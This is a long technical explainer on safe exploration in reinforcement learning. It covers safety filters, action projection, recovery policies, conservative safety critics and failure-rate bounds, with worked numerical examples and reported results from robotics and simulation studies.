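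Chow and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the environment's dynamics can repeatedly improve its policy without ever exceeding the limit, using each new policy as the next baseline. They can guarantee that it finds the best policy only if the baseline is already close to that policy, which they admit is hard to check. The Q-learning version uses neural networks to estimate the task value, the expected harm and the remaining time instead of calculating them exactly, so the proof doesn't cover it.

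The experiments used a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles on 30 per cent of the terrain. Agents could pass through obstacles, with a limit of either five or one per run. To make the task harder, training started from a randomised policy instead of a safe one. In some cases, the Lyapunov agents earned about as much reward as agents without a limit, and once they had found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe too. A Lagrangian method often earned less and was more likely to break the limit, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. The plots start at the first episode, so they include the period before the agents found a safe policy, when the theorem's safety guarantee did not apply.

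### When there are too many actions to list

An agent that sets a thrust or a steering angle has infinitely many actions, so it cannot check them all. SQRL instead draws several candidates from its policy and discards the risky ones. This works less well when fewer actions are safe. In the continuous version of the craft, 44 per cent of thrusts are viable at position 0.4, so ten random candidates are all fatal only 0.3 per cent of the time. Near the border of the viability kernel, where perhaps 2 per cent of thrusts are viable, all ten would be fatal 82 per cent of the time.

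A safety filter can instead replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is called projection. Projection requires a description of the safe actions and usually some computation at every step to find the nearest one. For example, at position 0.4 the viable thrusts run from 0.28 to 0.5, so if the policy proposes 0.1, the filter applies 0.28.

The filter also applies 0.28 if the policy proposes 0 or 0.2. All three proposals lead to the same outcome and reward, so the agent cannot learn from the results which was closest to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Policies for continuous actions usually improve by following the slope of the estimated value, but here the value is flat. In a worked example with a four-rotor drone, the policy settled on an unsafe proposal that the filter turned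 into a safe but inferior action.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building a filter into training. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the agent learns the value of the actions it proposes, and the learning algorithm needs no change. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, the agent learns the value of the corrected actions and calculates how each correction would change if the proposal changed. In principle, both lead to equally good policies. For a common class of algorithms with random policies, even the individual updates are identical.

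Treating the filter as part of the policy or as part of the environment makes a difference when the policy is deterministic. If the filter is part of the policy, aliasing always removes some of the learning signal. If it is part of the environment, the signal vanishes only when the value estimate is perfect, and a real network's errors can leave a usable gradient. In tests on four simulated tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on three. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

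Penalising unsafe proposals restores the missing slope. When the filter is in the environment, the designer subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. When the filter is in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict these penalties over the long run. The policy can instead be penalised only for the present correction, but this cannot push it further than the edge of the safe set. With the better of these two remedies, the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. However, large penalties harmed learning on the pendulum task, and any penalty slightly lowered the return for agents with random policies in a navigation task whose best route runs close to obstacles.

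In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) address the same problem for discrete actions. An agent may keep proposing forbidden actions if the machine only rejects them, so the researchers added a term to a deep Q-network's training objective that teaches it not to prefer those actions. The agent proposed forbidden actions less often during learning and approached good policies faster.

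### Agents that come to depend on the filter

Suppose a filter replaces every fatal action at height 3 with high thrust, and the craft records the outcome under the action it proposed. Whether it proposes falling, low thrust or high thrust, it stays at height 3 and earns nothing, so all three actions have a Q-value of 0. The craft therefore doesn't learn that only high thrust is safe. Without the filter, it would choose at random and make a fatal move two times in three. If each correction carried a penalty of 0.1, the two fatal proposals would have a value of −0.1, and the craft would choose high thrust even without the filter.

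*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this effect on a simulated drone. The filter uses a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead and changes an action only if no safe plan could follow it. The drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits slightly narrower than the figure, so following it exactly would have broken them. The agents trained with the filter, were penalized when it corrected their actions, and started from positions it had confirmed as safe. The table shows their return after training, out of a possible 250.

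| Weight of the correction penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter, the agent performed best when the penalty was small, but that agent could barely fly without it. At a penalty weight of 10, average performance was the same with or without the filter, though results varied widely without it. Every agent broke the limits when it flew without the filter, even if it flew well, but agents with larger penalties did so less often.

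During training, the filtered agents broke a limit on 0.22 per cent of steps. An agent with neither filter nor penalty did so on 82.8 per cent, and the best failure penalty reduced this to 67.0 per cent. Some violations remained with the filter because the researchers had softened its limits so that it would always find a solution. The count excludes the random manoeuvres the researchers used before training to measure the model's errors.

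Filtering also helped agents learn in fewer steps. In one comparison, agents with the filter and safe starting positions passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than an unprotected agent. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the protected agents would have needed roughly twice the computing time in that simulator. The saving in steps would matter more on a real drone, where each flight is slow and a crash is expensive.

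*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a simulated drifting car. The agent learned faster with the filter, which corrected it less and less over time. Early in training, though, the car strayed so far from its path that episodes ended prematurely, despite heavy corrections.

Oh and colleagues prove that a valid filter keeps the agent safe throughout training, and that it does not lower the best achievable performance if it is permissive enough. For the craft, a filter that permits only falling from height 1 and thrusting at heights 1 and 2 does not lower the best achievable reward, because the best plan needs no other action, but a filter that forbade every fall would leave the craft with no reward. In their experiments, filtering sped up learning more on some tasks than on others, and they leave open how large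 the speedup should be in general.

### Learning the filter next to the task

The filters of Markgraf and colleagues and of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues rely on a model of the system. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, learn one from experience. A task agent and a safety agent train at the same time in the same environment. The safety agent earns between 0 and 1 per step, more the further it is from danger, and a penalty of

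1 / ( γᵗ · (1 − γ) )

if it fails at time t. The penalty grows over the episode to cancel the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.8 it is 5 at the start and about 47 after ten steps. As a result, the correct safety values are positive for viable states and negative for unviable ones, however distant the failure is. Since the penalty grows without limit, episodes need a maximum length.

After training, the filter accepts the task agent's action if its safety value is above a threshold, which should be 0 in theory. Otherwise it replaces that action with the one that has the highest safety value. The two agents don't depend on each other, so the designer can combine the filter with a different task policy.

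The task agent learns as if it had no filter, so its values correspond to the unmasked maximum. It would assign a value of 2.44 to falling from height 2, but the filter would then hold the craft at height 3. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause such deadlocks when safety and the task conflict strongly.

The filter was tested on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal crossed a forbidden zone. Without the filter, the task policy had an average return of 46.4 but completed fewer than 2 per cent of episodes safely. With it, every episode was safe, but the return fell to 7.1. That was still the highest average among the methods with a perfect safety record, ahead of a Lagrangian method at 2.8 and a failure penalty at −2.1, although the results varied considerably between runs. The filter also kept three of four other policies safe in every episode, including one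 that acted at random, and kept the fourth safe in 98.8 per cent of episodes.

The threshold in these tests was 67, not 0, because the learned values were only approximate. A soft robotic limb needed a threshold of 90. The researchers had trained its filter in a simulator that was off by about 15 degrees on average. The limb stayed within the required 30 degrees of vertical, but the filter was very conservative. All these results come from tests after training. The task agent explored without the filter, and Sue and colleagues don't report how often it failed while the filter was learning.

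## What should the agent do when no safe action is left?

A mask that removes every action above the safety threshold can leave the agent with no actions. At height 4 this makes no difference, because the craft crashes whatever it does. But an agent can also run out of permitted actions in a state it could still survive.

Random disturbances can leave the agent with no safe action. Suppose high thrust at height 3 fails one time in twenty and lets the craft slip to height 4. With γ = 0.8, hovering at height 3 then has a discounted risk of about 0.13, and the two fatal actions each have a risk of 0.64, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out all three. The threshold also rules out falling from height 2, which has a risk of 0.107, so the masked craft reaches height 3 only if a disturbance such as a gust of wind pushes it there. It should then hover, because hovering has the lowest risk of the three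 actions, even though the threshold forbids it.

An estimate that is too strict can also put every action above the threshold, as the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues does early in training. A late warning is worse, because the crash may already be unavoidable by the time every action exceeds the threshold. In all these cases, the agent sees only a list of risks that are too high, so it can't tell whether it can still avoid a crash.

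### Choosing the least risky action

The simplest response is to take the action with the lowest estimated risk, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. This is enough for the craft. If the risk table describes the safest course open to the agent, picking the lowest entry at every step is already the best possible recovery policy.

Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk can fail when the critic's predictions assume a different course from the one the craft will follow. Suppose a gust leaves the craft with two options. The first takes it to height 3, where it could hover. The second starts a long fall that ends in a crash on the fourth move, whatever the craft does. If the critic's predictions assume random actions, the first option has a risk of 0.47, as in the earlier table, and the second has a risk of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. The rule therefore picks the second option, and the craft crashes.

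With continuous actions, even finding the lowest-risk action requires a search at every step. A recovery policy learns in advance how to choose such an action. It can also handle recoveries that take several coordinated moves, such as a robot stepping sideways to catch its balance. But the designer has to train another policy and decide when it should take over.

### From backup policies to learned resets

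The idea of handing over control is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues combined a safety function, which rates how safe a state is, with a backup policy that leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. They tested this on a simplified gas turbine simulation. A recent successor, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses several backup policies to construct a set of states from which they can keep the system safe, then trains another backup policy to enlarge this set. It aims for zero violations during training.

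In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns to rescue itself while it learns the task. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return the agent to its starting situation. The reset policy has its own reward, which for a walking robot is large when the robot stands upright. Before the agent carries out an action chosen by the forward policy, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a minimum, the agent cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and everything else earns 0, this Q-value is roughly the probability that the agent can get back.

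Several networks estimate the Q-value, and the designer chooses how the agent handles disagreement among them. Suppose five networks give 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the lowest acceptable value is 0.4. A pessimistic agent stops because one estimate is too low. An agent that uses the average, 0.58, continues. An optimistic agent also continues, because it stops only if all five estimates are too low.

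If the reset policy still fails after a set number of attempts, a person has to intervene, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. In a small grid with squares the agent could not leave, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, their method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training to reach the same final reward. For a simulated runner near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward.

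The last two comparisons overstate the gain in safety, because ordinary training uses a hard reset after every episode, even a successful one. The grid result is better evidence because only the minimum changed between runs. Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the minimum in the puck and cliff tasks. They don't describe any pre-training, so these figures include the resets the agent needed while its reset policy was still poor.

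The method treats an action as safe only if the agent can undo it, so it also rules out harmless irreversible moves, such as the craft's drop to height 3. The craft can still follow its best plan, which stays above height 3, but a task that required such a move would be impossible.

### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement to return to the start. Its recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state where the risk is acceptable. The agent also receives examples of failure before it begins the task.

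These examples come from simple scripts. In the navigation tasks, a script places the agent somewhere at random and steers it into the nearest obstacle. The examples don't need to show how to do the task. The agent uses them to pre-train a safety critic, with the same Bellman equation as SQRL, and a recovery policy that minimises the critic's predicted risk. All state-action pairs with a risk above the safety threshold form the recovery zone. During training on the task, each step runs as follows:

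1. The task policy, which maximises only the task reward, proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of that action in the present state.
3. If the pair is outside the recovery zone, the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. All three parts learn from the result.

The critic predicts how the two policies behave together, so falling from height 2 has a risk of 0 if a reliable recovery policy will make the craft hover at height 3.

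Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. One version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest predicted risk. The other learns a model of how the system moves, plans 5 to 15 steps ahead, and takes the first action of the plan with the lowest total risk.

### Learning from the action the agent did not take

When the recovery policy overrides a proposed action, the critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent took, but the task policy learns as if the agent had taken the proposed one.

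Recording the result under the proposed action helps, even though the craft took a different one, because it lets the agent correct outdated values. Suppose the craft's task Q-function still has a value of 1.8 for falling from height 3, left over from unrestricted training. Each time the craft proposes this fall, the recovery policy fires high thrust instead, and the craft stays where it is and earns no reward. If the agent recorded this result under high thrust, the 1.8 would never change. Dropping from height 2 to height 3 would look better than climbing back, which is the same error that the unmasked update caused.

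If the craft records the result as if it had carried out the proposed fall, one full update (α = 1) lowers the 1.8 to 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. The estimated value of dropping to height 3 is then only 2.15, less than the 2.22 for climbing, so the craft climbs. The recovery policy effectively becomes part of the task policy's environment. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling in a simulated task, the agent rarely succeeded. However, as with the filters in the previous section, the task policy may come to depend on being corrected.

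### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unrestricted soft actor-critic and five safe methods, including SQRL, a fixed failure penalty and a Lagrangian method. The six simulated tasks included steering through mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. A violation ended the episode. The score was successes plus 1 divided by violations plus 1, both counted over all training on the task.

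By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. In the block task, the version that planned ahead had the most successes and the fewest violations. The version without a model did much worse there, perhaps because planning compensates for errors in the critic. When a moving arm also got in the way of the block, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best alternative.

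The ratio makes small differences look large when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, while one with 100 successes and four violations scores about 20. The researchers also tuned the critic's discount factor and threshold for Recovery RL and reused those values for the other methods, which may have put SQRL at a disadvantage, but they tuned the other methods' penalty weights separately.

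The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but the test included only two other methods, the unrestricted agent and the Lagrangian method, and only three runs of each.

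These scores leave out the violations in the initial examples. For five of the tasks, the table shows how many violations those examples contained and how often the recovery policy was already in control when a later violation happened. Ranges span the results for the two versions of the recovery policy.

| Task | Recorded moves | Moves with a violation | Later violations with recovery policy in control |
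|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Block | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Block with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

On the surgical robot, more than a tenth of the moves recorded before the count began involved a violation. In two simpler navigation tasks, Recovery RL almost never violated a constraint during training, but its examples contained 455 moves with violations in one task and 778 in the other. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that such collisions are less dangerous than uncontrolled ones because people can supervise them. The comparison among methods with a safety critic is fair because they all received the same examples, but the unrestricted agent and the agent with a fixed penalty received none.

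Fewer examples might be enough. In the block task, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded moves instead of 20,000. If violations were as frequent as in the full set, those 1,000 moves would include about 18. Recovery RL did much worse without any pre-training. Stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task hurt performance less than removing pre-training did.

The last column separates two kinds of failure. In the block task, the critic nearly always gave a warning, but the rescue failed because either the recovery policy was too weak or the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the critic gave no warning, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. For the first kind of failure, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a person instead of using the recovery policy.

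### When two policies share control

Recovery RL uses Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO instead learns from actions that its own policy has just chosen. It makes the actions in a run more likely if the run goes better than expected, and less likely if it goes worse. If a recovery controller chose some of those actions, PPO adjusts the policy incorrectly. For example, suppose a controller fires high thrust at height 3 and the flight earns less than expected. PPO would make high thrust less likely, although it is the only safe action there.

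The standard correction weights each action by how likely the main policy was to choose it, compared with how likely the recovery controller was. For continuous actions this fails if the controller always gives the same action in the same state, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the recovery steps out of the policy update instead. The direction of improvement is the average over many runs of

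G · Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the total discounted reward of the run and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. The sum includes only the steps where the main policy acted. The rewards in G include everything that happened during and after a rescue, so the policy still learns that an action led to trouble. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this formula is unbiased for the combined behaviour of the two policies. The recovery controller's choices don't depend on the main policy's parameters, so they drop out of the derivative.

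They argue that relabelling, which is sound in Recovery RL, causes the same bias when combined with PPO. That claim is less certain. In their setup, the state alone triggers a rescue, so an overridden proposal has no effect on what follows. Its contributions to the update should therefore average to zero, adding noise but no bias.

SafeExplorer has no safety critic. The recovery controller takes over when the robot's height and tilt are too far from those of a normal upright pose, and the permitted distance grows during training. The method uses the outcome of each rescue to calculate the value of the state where the rescue began. It also trains the main policy to imitate the controller's actions, but only in rescues that succeeded.

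### Counting the falls of the recovery controller

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with plain PPO on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and the Unitree Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. They first trained a recovery controller for each robot, starting from deliberately awkward poses. The table gives the average number of falls over ten runs and the number of falls while training the controller.

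| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Training the controller | Reduction without controller's falls | Reduction with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column counts the controller's entire overhead against a single training run. Dividing that overhead among the 40 runs that shared the controller in this study would give reductions of 200, 29 and 18 times.

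It is hard to say how much of this comes from correcting the bias, because the version with the uncorrected update also lacked the other two parts. That version had 11, 5.2 and 3.4 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on the three robots. On HalfCheetah, the version with only the correction earned the lowest reward of any version. On Ant, where about 9 per cent of rescues failed, SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions without the selective imitation reached it in at most two.

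### A poor recovery controller can cause falls

Daneshmand and colleagues varied the quality of the controller on a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D. They collected 200 states in which the walker had begun to lose its balance and, without help, would almost always fall within 20 steps. They then measured how many of these falls each controller prevented.

| Share of test falls prevented | Falls during task training | Reward |
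|---|---|---|
| no controller | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best controller reduced falls by a factor of 3.9, or 3.6 counting the 1,027 falls during its pre-training. With the other two, the walker learned almost nothing and fell about three times as often as with PPO alone.

A controller that prevents 72 per cent of falls can still make the walker fall more often, because it takes over far more often than the walker would have fallen without it. In 8 million steps, PPO fell about once every 210 steps, while the walker with this controller fell once every 67. If the controller failed as often in training as in the test, it must have taken over about once every 19 steps. At that rate, it would have to succeed about 91 per cent of the time to match PPO. This estimate is rough because the states in training differ from those in the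 test, but it explains why a controller can cause more falls even when it succeeds well over half the time.

A good controller also has to take over early enough. Daneshmand and colleagues first used a measure of distance from the upright pose that missed many collapses. Even with the 97 per cent controller, the walker then fell between 33,000 and 35,500 times, almost as often as with PPO. The figure of 9,634 falls came from a better measure and a narrow permitted region. Widening this region raised the count to 17,722 and then to 29,984. But with the narrow region, the trained walker's reward dropped from 636 to 260 when the researchers switched the controller off.

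### When a separate recovery policy is worth its cost

An agent with few actions doesn't need a separate recovery policy if its critic identifies the safest course, since it can simply take the least risky action. A recovery policy becomes useful when actions are continuous and a rescue takes several coordinated moves. Even then, falling less often than plain PPO is a weak test. Daneshmand and colleagues also tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that train under a cost limit and need no recovery controller. On HalfCheetah, CPO fell 17 times and PPO-Lagrangian 9 times, compared with 183 for SafeExplorer when the controller's training is included. On Ant, CPO fell 838 times, compared with about 18,600 for SafeExplorer. SafeExplorer earned about 40 per cent more reward than either algorithm on HalfCheetah and more than twice as much as CPO on Ant, so on these two robots the controller's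 falls led to better performance, not greater safety. SafeExplorer had fewer total falls only on the Go1, with about 6,300 compared with 12,859 for the better of the two.

A recovery policy is much easier to justify when it can learn in a simulator, where falls do no damage, or when many tasks can share it. Training in a simulator only helps if the policy still works on the real robot, which Daneshmand and colleagues did not test. They recommend measuring how many falls a controller prevents before any training on the task begins. If a robot must learn its recovery policy from real falls and will use it for only one task, the two- to threefold reductions on Ant and the Go1 are a more realistic guide than the headline figures.

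## What happens when the safety estimate is wrong?

Masks, filters and recovery policies all depend on a safety estimate, which can be wrong in two ways. Rating a dangerous action as safe causes failures. Rating a safe action as dangerous reduces reward, and this error can last indefinitely because an agent that avoids an action collects no evidence about it.

Suppose the masked craft, with γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1, has a correct risk table except that low thrust at height 3 has a risk of 0 instead of 0.64. When the craft tries low thrust there, it drops to height 4 and crashes. The update for that move raises the estimate above the threshold, so the error causes only one crash.

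Now suppose the only mistake is an estimated risk of 0.3 for falling from height 1, perhaps because a neural network has generalised too widely from crashes lower down. The mask removes the fall, and both thrusts keep the craft at height 1. A craft that starts there never moves, so however long it trains, it never tries the one action that would correct the estimate. This error lowers the value of its best available plan from 2.78 to 0.

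*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same trap for an agent that starts with beliefs about the risk of each action. If the permitted risk is very low, actions that may be optimal are "simply never tested". According to the paper, any safety guarantee during learning has this drawback, because the agent has to avoid whatever it believes to be too dangerous.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with two paths to the goal. On the short path, a guard occasionally appears and causes a very high cost. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit, so a risk-averse agent should take it. When the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither path, which the paper attributes to the agent overestimating the long path's cost. An agent that explored more optimistically found the long path. But optimism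 about untested actions also makes an agent more likely to judge an unsafe action to be safe.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. At height 4, all three of the craft's actions have a true risk of 0.8. Suppose each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The lowest estimate is then 0.7 unless all three are too high, which happens one time in eight. On average, the lowest estimate is 0.725, which is below the true risk of 0.8.

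The masked craft's updates pass this lowest estimate back to height 3, where a fatal action gets an average risk of 0.58 instead of 0.64. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such errors can build up as each underestimate becomes the learning target for other estimates.

A threshold has a similar weakness when there are many actions. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.15, the threshold is 0.1, and each estimate is independently 0.06 too high or too low with equal probability. The mask should remove all ten, but the probability that it misses at least one is 99.9 per cent. If that action also has a high estimated reward, the agent will favour it.

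*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compared estimated with true costs in CPO and in the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, and found that both methods consistently underestimated costs during training. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* found severe underestimation in a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, using the average cost over 100 test episodes as the true value. To correct this, it replaces the estimate with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true cost probably does not exceed.

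### Raising the estimate where data are scarce

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the caution into the critic's training. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. That method lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data don't support, so that the agent isn't drawn to them by mistake. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign, so that the estimated risk of such actions goes up. The critic Q_C minimises

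½ · average of ( Q_C(s, a) − target )² + α · ( average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions )

The first part fits the critic to the usual Bellman target. The second part raises risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. These two effects cancel if the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the data.

In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one round of training:

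Q_C(s, a) = target + α · ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s, and β(a | s) is the share of recorded moves from s in which the agent took a. If the policy favours an action that is missing from the data, its estimate rises to the maximum, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues set at 1.

For example, suppose the craft chooses its actions at random. At height 2, the earlier table gave risks of 0.47 for falling, 0.21 for low thrust and 0.12 for high thrust. Suppose also that one sixth of the recorded moves from height 2 are falls, half are low thrust and a third are high thrust. With α = 0.5, the value used in the paper, the estimate for falling rises to 0.97. High thrust stays at 0.12, but low thrust drops to about 0.05.

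The average estimated risk under the policy rises from 0.27 to 0.38, as intended. But the estimate for low thrust is now lower than the estimate for high thrust, although low thrust is riskier, and low thrust would pass a threshold of 0.1. The critic can therefore be cautious on average and still underestimate the risk of an action that is common in the data.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic in two places. When the agent acts, it draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold changes after every batch of episodes:

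τ = (1 − γ) · (χ − share of episodes that failed in the last batch)

χ is the failure probability that the designer permits per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and failures in 1 per cent of recent episodes, τ is only 0.0002. If more than 3 per cent of recent episodes failed, τ is negative, and the agent simply takes the least risky candidate. Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates invites the selection error described above, which the raised estimates have to offset.

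The critic also shapes the policy itself, through a Lagrangian multiplier with χ as the limit. A limit δ on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps each policy update small.

### A bound at every update

The small updates make it possible to bound the failure probability of each new policy. Srinivasan and colleagues assumed an exact critic for their theorem, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues need one that overestimates risk by enough. They prove that, with high probability,

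failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · M/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more episodes. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much risk the policy's actions add. The last term covers the change of policy, since the critic learned from data that the old policy collected. M is the largest average amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choices raise or lower the risk.

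Nobody can calculate M before the update, so the paper uses the worst case, M = 2. With its settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is then about 2,800. A probability is never above 1, so the bound is useful only if Δ cancels most of this term. Cancelling all of it would require a Δ of at least 28, but Δ cannot exceed 2 if risk estimates lie between 0 and 1. M may be much smaller than 2 in practice, but unless Δ cancels part of the last term, M would have to be below about 0.0007 for that term to drop below 1.

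A larger α increases Δ but makes the critic reject almost every action. An agent that kept drawing candidates until it found an acceptable action might never move, so the researchers stop at 100. They acknowledge that this limit breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, but report that the guarantee holds for most of training.

### Fewer failures, but not zero

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, and failed after 25 steps in the traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task, and without pushing it out of a marked area in another. The Laikago, a four-legged robot, had to walk without falling.

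The researchers compared their method with an unrestricted agent, the same agent with a failure penalty of 10, CPO, and a version of Leave No Trace with 20 networks. Their method failed up to 50 per cent less often during training than earlier safe exploration methods, and it earned about as much reward or more. CPO and the Leave No Trace version also got close to zero failures, but later. Each result is an average of only four runs.

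The failure counts begin with the first training episode. On the Laikago, every method started from a controller that could already stand, so the counts leave out any falls while that controller was learning. In another test on the car task, the researchers gave every method 1,000 recorded moves labelled as safe or unsafe. Failures dropped for all methods, most clearly for the researchers' own, but this count leaves out any time the car spent in traps while they collected the data.

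Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with the limit χ set to 0, there were "quite a few failures". Bharadhwaj and colleagues say this is because the neural network is inaccurate early in training, which the theory does not fully account for, and because the method limits the probability of failure, not the number of failures. They also point out that an agent that learns only from a failure label must fail a few times before it can predict failures. After about 500 episodes, the average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit.

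### How many failures a one per cent risk allows

A failure probability of 1 per cent per episode gives an average of 100 failures over 10,000 episodes. If episodes fail independently at this rate, about 95 per cent of training runs will have between 80 and 120 failures. The probability of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The chance of at least one failure reaches about 50 per cent after only 69 episodes. The limit of 3 per cent in the main experiments of Bharadhwaj and colleagues would allow an average of 300 failures over 10,000 episodes.

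For a 95 per cent chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a failure, the risk per episode must be at most about one in 195,000. Confirming a risk that low with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 600,000 test episodes without a failure.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also propose lowering the limit during training in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of episodes so far. They prove that the total number of failures then grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, though the proof again requires Δ to cancel the last term of the bound. A limit of 1/√t falls to 1 per cent at episode 10,000, by which point it has allowed about 199 failures, twice as many as a constant limit of 1 per cent. The total it allows never stops growing, but after a million episodes it is about 2,000, compared with 10,000 for the constant limit.

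### Disagreement as a warning

A single critic returns one number for each action, whether it has learned from a thousand similar situations or none. An ensemble of critics that start from different random values can distinguish these cases, because their estimates tend to be similar where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere.

Like the pessimistic version of Leave No Trace, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the most cautious estimate, here the highest of four predicted costs. If each estimate is too low half the time, independently of the others, all four are too low only one time in sixteen. The other fifteen times, the highest estimate is too high, so the agent rejects more safe actions. Networks that learn from the same data tend to share errors, so the protection is weaker than this calculation suggests.

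*SEVI* (2026), a method for real robots, treats uncertainty as a separate reason to stop. It checks both the predicted risk of an action and the critic's uncertainty about it. A single network predicts both, which takes less time than running several. *BCPPO* (2026) cautions that disagreement between critics can come from unstable training as well as from missing data, and that it does not prove an action unsafe. Critics may also agree that an unsafe action is low-risk if their training data contains no crashes.

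*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) looked at what happens just before a failure. Its agents learned to move either a drone or a cart balancing a pole to many different positions. A safety policy, trained beforehand in simulation, took over when the situation became too risky. The main measure of risk was the number of steps the safety policy would need to return to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes.

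For the cart, the researchers trained four safety policies and used each in three runs of 500,000 steps. The agent made no mistakes in any of the three runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst. The method and settings were the same, so the difference came from random variation between the four safety policies. These counts exclude mistakes made during each safety policy's 2 million steps of pre-training.

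In every failure Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined with these settings, the safety policy was already in control, so the agent had detected the danger but switched too late. In an episode they describe as typical, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake. They infer that the safety policy had little training in those situations, and suggest using disagreement to trigger the switch. They did not test this or report how often the critics disagreed without a mistake following, so such a trigger might raise many false alarms.

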